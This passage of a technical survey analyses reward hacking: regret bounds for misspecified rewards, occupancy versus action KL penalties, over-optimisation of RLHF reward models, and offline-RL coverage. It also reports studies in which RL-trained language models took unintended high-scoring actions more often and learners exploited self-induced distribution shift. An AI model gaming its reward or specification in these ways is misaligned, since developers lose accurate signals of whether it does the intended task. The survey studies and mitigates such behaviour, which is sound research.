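Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment responds smoothly to the policy and the objective includes a large enough penalty (λ/2)‖d‖² on the occupancy measure d, here without the factor (1−γ). With S states and sensitivities ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions, the penalty must satisfy

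λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1−γ)⁴

For eleven states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ has to exceed about 250,000, which would far outweigh rewards of size 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence at a practical one. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the convergence result to environments with linear structure. A learner that has only samples sees the new environment only through the policy it deployed, so Mandal and colleagues need a further assumption about overlap between visited states.

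It is hard to verify that an environment responds smoothly to a change in policy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) points out that smoothness can fail when other agents react abruptly, and that a deterministic stable policy may then not exist. For example, if an agent cannot see the cheese and a household always puts it at the end the agent visits less, then whichever way the agent walks, the other way would have been better.

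Mandal therefore studies random mixtures of policies and two standards of stability for them. *Local* stability weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state, and an algorithm can approach it without any assumption about how the environment responds. *Global* stability weights them by how often the alternative policy visits each state. In one constructed example, a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture stays a fixed distance from global stability. The local standard can miss an improvement that is reached through states the deployed policies seldom enter, the same gap that the base policy's data had at the door.

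In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the broader term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Snow on the roads is not such a shift for a crash predictor trained in summer, because it would fall without the predictor. The term covers both the opened door and the household's response. Which of these counts as a change of environment depends on what the state includes. If the state did not record whether the door was open, opening it would look like a change in p.

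Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner will exploit such shifts. In one test, the best immediate prediction for two random quantities was 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict later. Learners given only ordinary gradient training did not exploit this. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which runs several learners and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. These learners often did exploit it, because the selection step rewarded later performance. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, removed the effect in these simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service.

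### Old skills in a new environment

Some failures require both a new environment and a skilled policy. In the door example, suppose the room behind the door is empty at first. An agent that can open doors has no reason to open this one, so it walks right, like the base policy. If a single dish is then placed in cell −3, the skilled agent goes through the door, while the base policy still walks right because it can't open it.

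| | Room empty | Dish in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Policy that can open the door | 0.656 | 0 |

The entries are intended returns. The return falls by 0.656 from the top left to the bottom right, and the whole loss appears at whichever change is made second, the environment or the policy. So the loss cannot be uniquely divided into an exogenous part and a policy-induced part. Testing the skilled agent in the old room would not have revealed the problem, and neither would testing the base policy in the new one.

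Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, made a comparison close to the one in the right-hand column. They tested four pairs of language models, before and after reinforcement learning on data that included mathematics and programming, in eight new settings where an unintended action scored well. Training raised the rate of such actions in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings, which most resembled the training, and 43 per cent in the others, such as customer service and sales. In some of the more complicated settings, the models from before this training often made too little progress to exploit anything.

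## Bounding regret by reward error and state visitation

In the door example, the frozen proxy gives the wrong reward for only one move, the step onto the dish behind the door, but the agent that maximises it loses its entire intended return. The regret a wrong reward can cause depends on the size of the error and on how often certain policies visit the state-action pairs where the error occurs. Multiplying every return by (1−γ) reduces the loss in the door example from 0.656 to 0.0656.

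Let π* be an optimal policy for R and π̂ an optimal policy for R̃. Adding and subtracting both policies' proxy returns splits the regret of π̂ into three brackets:

J(π*,R) − J(π̂,R) = [J(π*,R) − J(π*,R̃)] + [J(π*,R̃) − J(π̂,R̃)] + [J(π̂,R̃) − J(π̂,R)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy beats π̂ under R̃. Dropping it and writing the other two as sums over visits gives

regret ≤ Σ [μ_π*(s,a) − μ_π̂(s,a)] [R(s,a) − R̃(s,a)]

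If training stops within ε of the optimum for R̃, the right side grows by ε.

In the door example, R − R̃ is −1 on the move to the second dish and 0 everywhere else. The best policy never makes that move, and the learned policy makes it with occupancy 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729, so the bound is 0.0729, slightly above the true regret of 0.0656. When the cheese moves to −5 in the plain corridor, the bound is 0.131, twice the true regret. The gap comes from the dropped bracket, because the cheese-seeking policy earns nothing under the proxy.

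The sum has two parts. Σ μ_π*(R − R̃) measures how far the proxy undervalues the best policy. The task fixes that policy before anyone fits a reward, so a designer could in principle cover it with data from a good expert. Σ μ_π̂(R̃ − R) measures how far the proxy overvalues the learned policy, and nobody can compute it in advance. The learned policy doesn't exist until someone has optimised R̃, and optimisation favours policies whose returns R̃ exaggerates. In the door example the whole bound comes from this part. (Pessimistic methods in offline learning can remove it by counting poorly covered states against a policy.)

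### Three ways to measure the error

The crudest measure is ‖R − R̃‖∞, the largest absolute difference between the two rewards over all state-action pairs. Each occupancy measure adds up to 1, so the absolute differences between two of them add up to at most 2, and

regret ≤ 2‖R − R̃‖∞

This bound doesn't require knowing which state-action pairs each policy visits, but a large error at a single pair can make it too loose to be useful. For the door, the bound is 2, about thirty times the best possible return. A constant error cancels in the decomposition, so shifting the error by ½ first lowers the bound to 1. Work on robust decision processes often assumes that the proxy is within a constant of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues object that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

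A reward model's training error is an average over data, so a more useful bound starts from the average absolute error on the base policy's visits, ε₁ = Σ μ_base |R − R̃|. Let C_π be the largest value of μ_π/μ_base over all pairs, which is the concentrability coefficient of π. Multiplying and dividing by μ_base shows that the average error on the visits of π is at most C_π ε₁, so

regret ≤ (C_π* + C_π̂) ε₁

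The remaining bound replaces the largest ratio with an average, for which it needs a measure of distance between distributions. Two are common:

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P − Q)²/Q = Σ P (P/Q) − 1

The first is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the second the chi-squared divergence. Both are 0 when P and Q are equal. Now write e for the error R − R̃ and σ_e for its standard deviation on the base policy's visits. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the product of two root sums of squares, gives

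|Σ (μ_π − μ_base) e| ≤ √χ²(μ_π‖μ_base) × σ_e

Applying it once to π* and once to π̂ yields

regret ≤ [√χ²(μ_π*‖μ_base) + √χ²(μ_π̂‖μ_base)] σ_e

Suppose the base policy takes the door route in 1 episode in 100 and walks right in the others. The average absolute error under the base policy is then 0.000729. The learned policy always takes the door route, so C_π̂ = 100, and its χ² divergence from the base policy is 34.1.

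| Quantity in the door example | Value |
|---|---|
| True regret | 0.066 |
| Decomposition | 0.073 |
| Density-ratio bound | 0.074 |
| χ² bound | 0.159 |
| Worst-case error bound | 2 |

The agent loses as much return as it possibly can, so no valid bound could be lower than 0.066. The χ² bound is looser than the density-ratio bound here because the error is rare and large, and squaring gives large errors more weight. The ranking can reverse when a policy visits a pair much more often than the data does. For example, if a pair makes up a thousandth of the policy's visits but a millionth of the data, it raises C_π to 1,000 but adds only about 1 to χ².

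KL divergence is much less sensitive than χ² to states the base policy rarely visits. KL is 1.65 for the door policy. If the base policy took the door route once in 10,000 episodes instead of once in 100, KL would rise to 3.24 and χ² to about 3,440. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that this is because the log of the ratio μ_π/μ_base contributes linearly to KL and exponentially to χ².

### A bound built on correlation

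The bounds above use the absolute size of the error, but a proxy can be useful even if it is on a different scale from the intended reward, as with average speed and commuting time, which have different units. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore base their bound on r, the positive correlation that their definition of a proxy requires. They also replace regret with a comparison to the base policy, and call it *reward hacking* when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower intended return than the base policy.

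Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards on the base policy's visits. Their Theorem 5.1 holds for every policy π that stays on pairs the base policy visits:

[J(π,R) − J(π_base,R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) { [J(π,R̃) − J(π_base,R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √((1−r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_base)) }

For the proof, standardise both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them Z (intended) and Z̃ (proxy). Then split the proxy:

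Z̃ = rZ + W

The remainder W has mean 0, is uncorrelated with Z, and has variance 1 − r². A policy can raise its proxy score by raising Z, as the designer wants, or by raising W, which adds no intended reward. The same Cauchy–Schwarz step as before shows that moving from the base policy to π can raise the average of W by at most √(1−r²) × √χ². Any proxy gain beyond this bound must come from Z, and dividing that excess by r converts it into intended reward.

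At r = 0.9, the penalty is √0.19 = 0.436 standard deviations of the proxy when χ² = 1, and 0.872 when χ² = 4. The theorem guarantees an improvement in the intended reward only if the policy's gain on the proxy exceeds this penalty. The bracket containing the penalty is divided by r, so the penalty is 0.484 or 0.969 standard deviations of the intended reward, respectively.

Despite the factor 1/r, a worse proxy doesn't give a larger guarantee, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee is therefore at most (1 − √(1−r²))/r times √χ², which is 0.63√χ² at r = 0.9 and 0.15√χ² at r = 0.3.

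Whether any policy can achieve a positive guarantee depends on the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a small problem in which no policy makes the bound positive, even though some policy improves both rewards without leaving the visited pairs. For every such r, there is also a problem in which maximising the bound yields the best policy for the intended reward. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most a tenth of the variance of R, then r is at least 0.9. If the base policy is close to optimal, the bound on improvement becomes a bound on regret.

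The base policy that opens the door once in 100 episodes has r = 0.994. The policy that always opens it gains 0.03 standard deviations on the proxy and has a penalty of 0.64, so by the theorem its intended return can fall by at most 0.61 standard deviations. It actually falls by 0.26, which is the entire return. This loss is possible despite a correlation of 0.994 because the policy moves so far from the base policy.

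Multiplying the bound by constants turns it into a training objective:

maximise J(π,R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π‖μ_base), with λ = σ_R̃ √(1−r²)

In the door example, the best mixture of the two routes under this objective is the base policy, which still goes through the door on one trip in 100. The penalty prevents the collapse, but it also discourages the agent from giving up those useless trips. No value of λ makes always walking right score higher than the base policy, because always walking right has a slightly lower proxy return and differs from the base policy, which the objective penalizes.

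### Perfect correlation on visited states

At r = 1 the penalty vanishes, and a policy covered by the theorem gains exactly as many standard deviations of intended reward as of proxy reward. The proxy can still separate from the intended goal under other policies, and the correlation gives no warning of it. In the original door example, the base policy always walks right, and the two rewards agree on every pair it visits, so r = 1. The door policy leaves those pairs at its first step, so the theorem does not apply to it. In that case χ² is infinite and 1 − r² is zero, so their product is undefined.

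The condition about visited pairs is also more restrictive than it looks. A deterministic base policy takes only one action in each state it reaches, so any policy that stays on its visited pairs must behave the same way. If the base policy moved left and right at random without opening the door, the theorem would cover every policy that leaves the door shut, and the proxy would be perfectly accurate for all of them.

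A designer also cannot be sure of being in the safer case, where r is slightly below 1. The base policy that opens the door on average once in 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of never opening it in a sample of 100 episodes. The measured correlation is then exactly 1, and the recommended penalty is 0.

The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so the inequality still holds when the environment changes, as long as the agent encounters no new state-action pairs. Moving the cheese violates this condition because it makes every state new.

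### Why similar actions are not enough

The objective above compares the states that two policies visit. A simpler penalty averages the divergence between their action distributions, π(·|s) and π_base(·|s), over the states that π visits. Developers use a KL penalty of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model using a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

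Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement. For any divergence in a broad family, and any scaling of it, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalised objective but lowers the intended return. In their counterexample, the agent can permanently leave a certain state. Staying earns +1 under the intended reward and −1 under the proxy, and these values are reversed once the agent has left. In the remaining states, the two rewards agree and the agent's choices make no difference.

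In an example with r = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 at each step, and the altered policy leaves with probability 0.02. The policies differ only slightly in a single state, but the difference repeats at every step and cuts the time spent in the good state by a third. The proxy return rises by 0.0166 and the intended return falls by the same amount. The action-based KL divergence is about 0.00007, so a penalty with weight 1 has almost no effect. A weight of 1,000 would prevent this particular change, but the problem returns when the discount factor is closer to 1. The occupancy penalty from Theorem 5.1 is 0.0327, about twice the proxy gain, so it prevents the change.

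A cost-based proxy for blood-glucose control rewards giving less insulin. In a simulation, a policy that gave slightly less at each step than the base policy similarly led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that answers one prompt with one response, the two KL divergences are equal, because the model's actions do not affect which prompt it sees. They are equal even if each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ when developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

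### Results in five environments

Occupancy measures can't be calculated exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO), trains a second network to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. This network's output estimates the log of μ_π/μ_base, and ORPO lowers the reward on pairs where the ratio is high. Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in five environments.

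| Environment | Intended reward | Proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes | average speed | imitates a model of human driving |
| Pandemic | includes political cost of restrictions | leaves that cost out | imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | low health risk | low insulin cost | imitates a standard controller |
| Language model | score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model | score from a 70-million-parameter one | fine-tuned on example responses |
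| Tomato gridworld | watered tomatoes | also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | trained on the intended reward, plus 10% random actions |

The next table gives median intended returns over five random seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best action penalty | Best occupancy penalty | Trained on intended reward |
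|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | (equivalent) | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy did worse than the base policy in every environment. With an occupancy penalty, the agent closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and training on the intended reward in traffic and glucose control. In the pandemic simulation it closed only about a fifth, so the policy no longer hacked the reward but still had large regret. The best pandemic result came from a KL penalty on occupancy, which the theorem does not cover; the best χ² result was −10.68. Action penalties brought almost no improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations,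 and a χ² penalty on states alone improved the traffic score only from −2.28 to −2.18.

The gain for the language model was also small. An automatic judge preferred the χ²-trained model's responses to the base model's 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for KL. The difference in reliability was larger, as the χ² model's win rate stayed between 52 and 54 per cent across five seeds, while one KL run fell to 12 per cent. The "intended" reward in this environment is another learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

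These scores use the best penalty weight, and finding that weight required access to the intended reward. The scores were sensitive to the weight. In traffic control, using a quarter of the best weight lowered the score from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as using no penalty. In glucose control, using five times the best weight gave −113.3, well below the base policy's score. Exact maximisation of the objective could always return the base policy, so the glucose result must come from approximate training rather than from the theorem.

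### Exact worst cases and other safeguards

Theorem 5.1 is a valid bound but not the tightest one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary choose the intended reward from all functions that have correlation r with the proxy, and calculate the worst choice exactly. If g is the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations, the gain in intended reward is at least

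rg − √(1−r²) √(χ² − g²)

At r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, this guarantees 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 from Theorem 5.1. The two bounds cross zero at the same point, g = √((1−r²)χ²), so they guarantee improvement for the same policies. They rank those policies differently, so the choice of bound affects which one training will pick.

The formula keeps the condition about visited pairs because the adversary can make the intended reward arbitrarily low on any other pair. Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's policies still visited some pairs that the base policy never did. The network that estimates the ratios had been updated too few times to detect these pairs, and training it more reduced the visits considerably.

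Policies trained on the new objective had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, but the evaluation left out trajectories that reached unseen pairs and reported their frequency separately. The worst-case scores therefore exclude the region where the worst-case return has no lower bound. The designer must also still guess r. Liu and colleagues chose it by worst-case return, which at least requires no access to the intended reward, and their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

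The paper's second method assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. Because the same weights apply to all pairs, the adversary can no longer assign arbitrary values to unseen ones. The solution requires inverting a matrix of feature averages under the base policy, which is impossible in the corridor's training level because the cheese and dish features are always equal there. The method's advantage also shrank when the evaluation used features missing from training.

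Another objection is that any penalty for leaving a trusted policy also penalises real improvement, as with the useless trips through the door. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) drops the reference policy and screens the agent's experience instead. When a new transition brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm simulates further training with and without it. It then scores both resulting policies with its current estimate of return, and discards the transition if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, final performance was comparable to that of agents trained on the intended reward.

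The method needs initial data free of hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions where they had removed the opportunity to hack, so they had to know what that opportunity was. In the robot tasks, data from random behaviour was enough, because it rarely triggered the flaw. The accompanying guarantee resembles the worst-case error bound. If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both simulated policies, the algorithm rejects any transition whose inclusion would lower the true return by more than 2ε. One of those policies has learned from the suspect transition, so the estimate must be accurate for behaviour that the initial data may not contain.

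## How a reward model with low training error can yield high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data from the base policy. The density-ratio bound multiplies that error by a ratio of visit frequencies. An example with a single decision shows how large the product can get. Suppose an agent chooses one of three rooms, and the learned reward is exact in two of them.

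| Room | Base policy's choice | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (cheese) | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| y (empty) | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| z (dish) | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The mean absolute error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, and the correlation between the two rewards on the base policy's choices is 0.998. A policy that maximises the learned reward always chooses z and earns no true reward, so its regret is 0.9. A preference test would hardly reveal the error either, because the model reverses the true order in only one in a thousand pairs of rooms drawn from the base policy.

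For the model to prefer a bad room to the best one, its errors on the two rooms must add up to at least the difference Δ in their true rewards. If the base policy chooses the rarer of the two with probability p, a mean error of ε allows this only when

Δ ≤ ε/p

With ε = p = 0.001, the limit on regret is 1, which excludes no possible value. If the base policy chose z 1% of the time, the same mean error would limit regret to 0.1. In problems with many steps, the limit also depends on how often any policy can reach z. If even the policy that reaches z most often does so in only one episode in 500, an error of 1 at z can cause a regret of at most 0.002.

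The direction of the error also matters, and an average of absolute errors doesn't show it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes two harmful cases. In the first, a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the best one, as z does, and maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking. In the second, the bad output's proxy reward is only mediocre. If z's were 0.6, for example, the cheese would still be the optimum, but training could stall near z before reaching it because 0.6 is above the base policy's average of 0.451.

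### More data from the same policy

A sample of 1,000 choices by the base policy misses z with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, as does a separate validation set of the same size. The probability that both miss z is about 14 per cent, and in that case the value the model gives z doesn't affect the measured error. A 95 per cent chance of seeing z at least once requires about 3,000 choices, or about three million if the base policy enters z once in a million choices.

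The problem is worse in large environments because they have many rare states. Suppose the base policy spreads a tenth of its choices evenly over 1,000 bad rooms. A sample of 1,000 choices leaves about 905 of those rooms unseen, and if even one of them has a learned reward above 0.9, the optimiser will choose a bad room.

### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

Training moves toward z gradually, and the true return may improve on the way. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) gives a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a finite MDP, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Return is linear in occupancy, so each reward function defines a direction in which return grows fastest.

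For the three rooms, the polytope is a triangle with corners g, y and z. Steepest ascent on the learned reward, starting from the base policy, moves probability from y to both g and z. When y reaches zero, the policy chooses g with probability 0.71 and z with probability 0.29, and the true return has risen from 0.45 to 0.64. The path must then follow the edge between g and z, where the proxy return can rise only if the agent gives up cheese for the dish. Along this edge, the proxy return rises from 0.93 to 1 while the true return falls to 0.

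The first stretch of the path is generally safe. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, measured within the polytope, is below 90 degrees, the true return rises as long as the path stays in the interior. At each boundary the path changes direction, and the new direction may reduce the true return. The proxy gain per unit of distance also shrinks along the path, which makes such a change more likely under heavier optimisation.

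Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in gridworlds, cliff-walking tasks, trees and MDPs with random transitions. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. That figure includes drops of any size, and the rewards were random, so it is not an estimate of how often a fitted reward model fails.

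"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" gives an early-stopping rule that requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the next step's gain in proxy return, divided by the distance the step moves the occupancy measure, is less than sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector. Up to that point, return cannot have fallen under any reward function within angle θ of the proxy.

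The angle in the three-room example is 65 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The first stretch gains 0.78 per unit of distance and the second only 0.07, so the rule stops at the bend, with a true return of 0.64. The policy avoids the collapse but misses 29 per cent of the attainable reward. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment.

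The rule depends on an accurate estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward-learning method and the amount of data, or from resource-intensive evaluations of the true reward. Data from the base policy can make the estimate badly misleading, because the angle gives z as much weight as any other room. A designer who converted the correlation of 0.998 into an angle would get 4 degrees and a threshold of 0.055. The second stretch is above that threshold, so training would continue to z.

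### Proxies that no policy can exploit

A designer might hope for a proxy that is safe however hard the agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

Two reward functions are unhackable if switching policies never raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. On the set of all stationary policies, which choose actions by the current state alone, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Two linear functions on a region with volume either have parallel contours or rank some pair of nearby points in opposite orders. The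 result still holds if only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered, because that set also has volume.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones. If the set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. If the learned reward for z were 0.5, the proxy and true rewards would not rank any two of the three deterministic policies in opposite orders. They would do so for some policies if random choices were allowed. For example, always choosing z would score 0.5 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward, while splitting choices evenly between g and y would score 0.45 on both.

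That modified proxy is hackable, but maximising it still leads directly to the cheese. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation.

### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty limits the optimisation. With weight β, the objective is

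maximise J(π,R̃) − β D_KL(π‖π_base)

In a one-step problem, the solution multiplies each base probability by exp(R̃/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the three rooms this gives:

| β | KL divergence | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 6.66 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

At β = 0.1, the regret is only 0.005, even with the same reward model that caused a regret of 0.9. Always choosing z gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.001) = 6.9 and only 0.1 more proxy reward than the cheese, so the penalty outweighs the gain. At β = 0.01, the penalty is too weak to prevent the policy from choosing z. Pinsker's inequality implies that a KL divergence of K can raise the average error by at most √(K/2) when errors lie between 0 and 1.

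The guarantee depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. The paper proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily small. If V is light-tailed, that policy's true utility is hardly better than the base policy's.

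The construction makes extreme outcomes slightly more common. Suppose a policy produces a proxy reward above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The extreme outcomes then contribute at least 10 to its average proxy reward. How far the policy diverges from the base policy depends on how often the base policy exceeds t.

| t | New probability | KL if base tail is e^(−t) | KL if base tail is 1/t³ | χ² if base tail is 1/t³ |
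|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The KL divergence needed to gain the extra proxy reward stays near 10 with the exponential tail but approaches zero with the heavy tail. Measuring KL between occupancy measures instead of action distributions does not remove the problem.

The χ² divergence grows in this example, so a penalty on it would block the policy. This works only when the variance is finite; with a base tail of 1/t^1.5, the χ² divergence vanishes too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²) at order 2. For tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), where θ is now a tail parameter, the paper shows that a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the inflation of the proxy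 finite even when θ is below 1, where a fixed limit on KL does not.

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist near the base policy, but whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They searched for high-scoring text and found none that raised the average reward enough to justify the KL divergence it added. Using the best text they found in 1 per cent of answers would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out rarer texts with more extreme scores.

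Kwa and colleagues prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty drives true utility up without bound. Without independence, optimisation can fail even when the tails are light. In one of their examples, the error averages zero at every level of V but is large only where V is mediocre, so selecting for extreme proxy scores selects mediocre outcomes. The three rooms also violate independence because all the error is in a room with no true reward, so the true return in the KL table falls even though the error never exceeds 1.

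### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models on its preferences. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first grew like the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or declined. The 2022 study found no clean law for the effect of data.

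Aouad and colleagues derive one from a model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the gain over the base policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. A larger KL budget stops helping once K passes the logarithm, so the budget should grow only like log(pM). At p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the data-limited ceiling by just 37 per cent.

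Best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, gives some intuition for the logarithm. In the three-room example, the best of 1,000 draws is z with probability 0.63, which is also the probability that 1,000 training samples contain z. Best-of-N selection reaches states about as rare as those found in N training samples, and its KL divergence is roughly log N.

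To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model and measured the peak gold reward at each data size. A curve in √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

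Optimizing a proxy reward can reduce accuracy even when the reported KL divergence is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. The logged KL never exceeded 0.008. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small over whole answers could change the probability of a correct answer by at most about 6 percentage points. The logged figure may be an average per token, or the small test set may exaggerate the fall. By the end of training, though, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had dropped by 0.43.

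Validation accuracy can mislead in the same way as mean error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that generate reasoning before giving a score. These models consistently beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was optimised against them.

The KL divergence also does not capture how training proceeds. Developers sometimes reset the reference policy to the current policy partway through training, which in theory leads to the same optimum as a weaker penalty without resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the two methods achieved similar proxy rewards but that resets gave a significantly higher true reward, and attributes the difference to optimisation dynamics.

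Retraining the reward model on the optimised policy's outputs supplies data that the base policy lacks. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining reduced over-optimisation from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated the problem. Another approach is to lower the reward estimates where data are sparse. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on such a reward did not need a KL penalty.

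## Data coverage and pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed log of experience and cannot try anything new. A central technique is to lower estimates where data are sparse. Offline learning suits fields such as medicine and education. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that people are part of the environment in these fields, accurate simulators are hard to build, and experiments can do harm.

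The log consists of N records (s, a, r, s′), whose state-action pairs come from a distribution μ_D. The recorded rewards are the intended ones, though they may be noisy, so errors come from pairs that the log contains rarely or never. The concentrability coefficient of a policy π, used earlier with the base policy's visits, now measures how well the log covers π:

C_π = max over (s,a) of μ_π(s,a) / μ_D(s,a)

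C_π is infinite if π visits a pair that never occurs in the data. *Single-policy coverage* means that C_π is finite for one policy of interest, usually the optimal one. The optimal policy's coefficient is written C*. *All-policy coverage* means that the largest C_π over all candidate policies is finite.

Suppose the log comes from the corridor's training level, and the agent walked right in 90% of episodes and left in the other 10%. The right-walking policy is optimal and has C* = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, while the left-walking policy has a coefficient of 10. A policy that takes two steps right and then turns back has an infinite coefficient, because the log never contains "left" in cell 2. The log therefore has single-policy coverage but not all-policy coverage.

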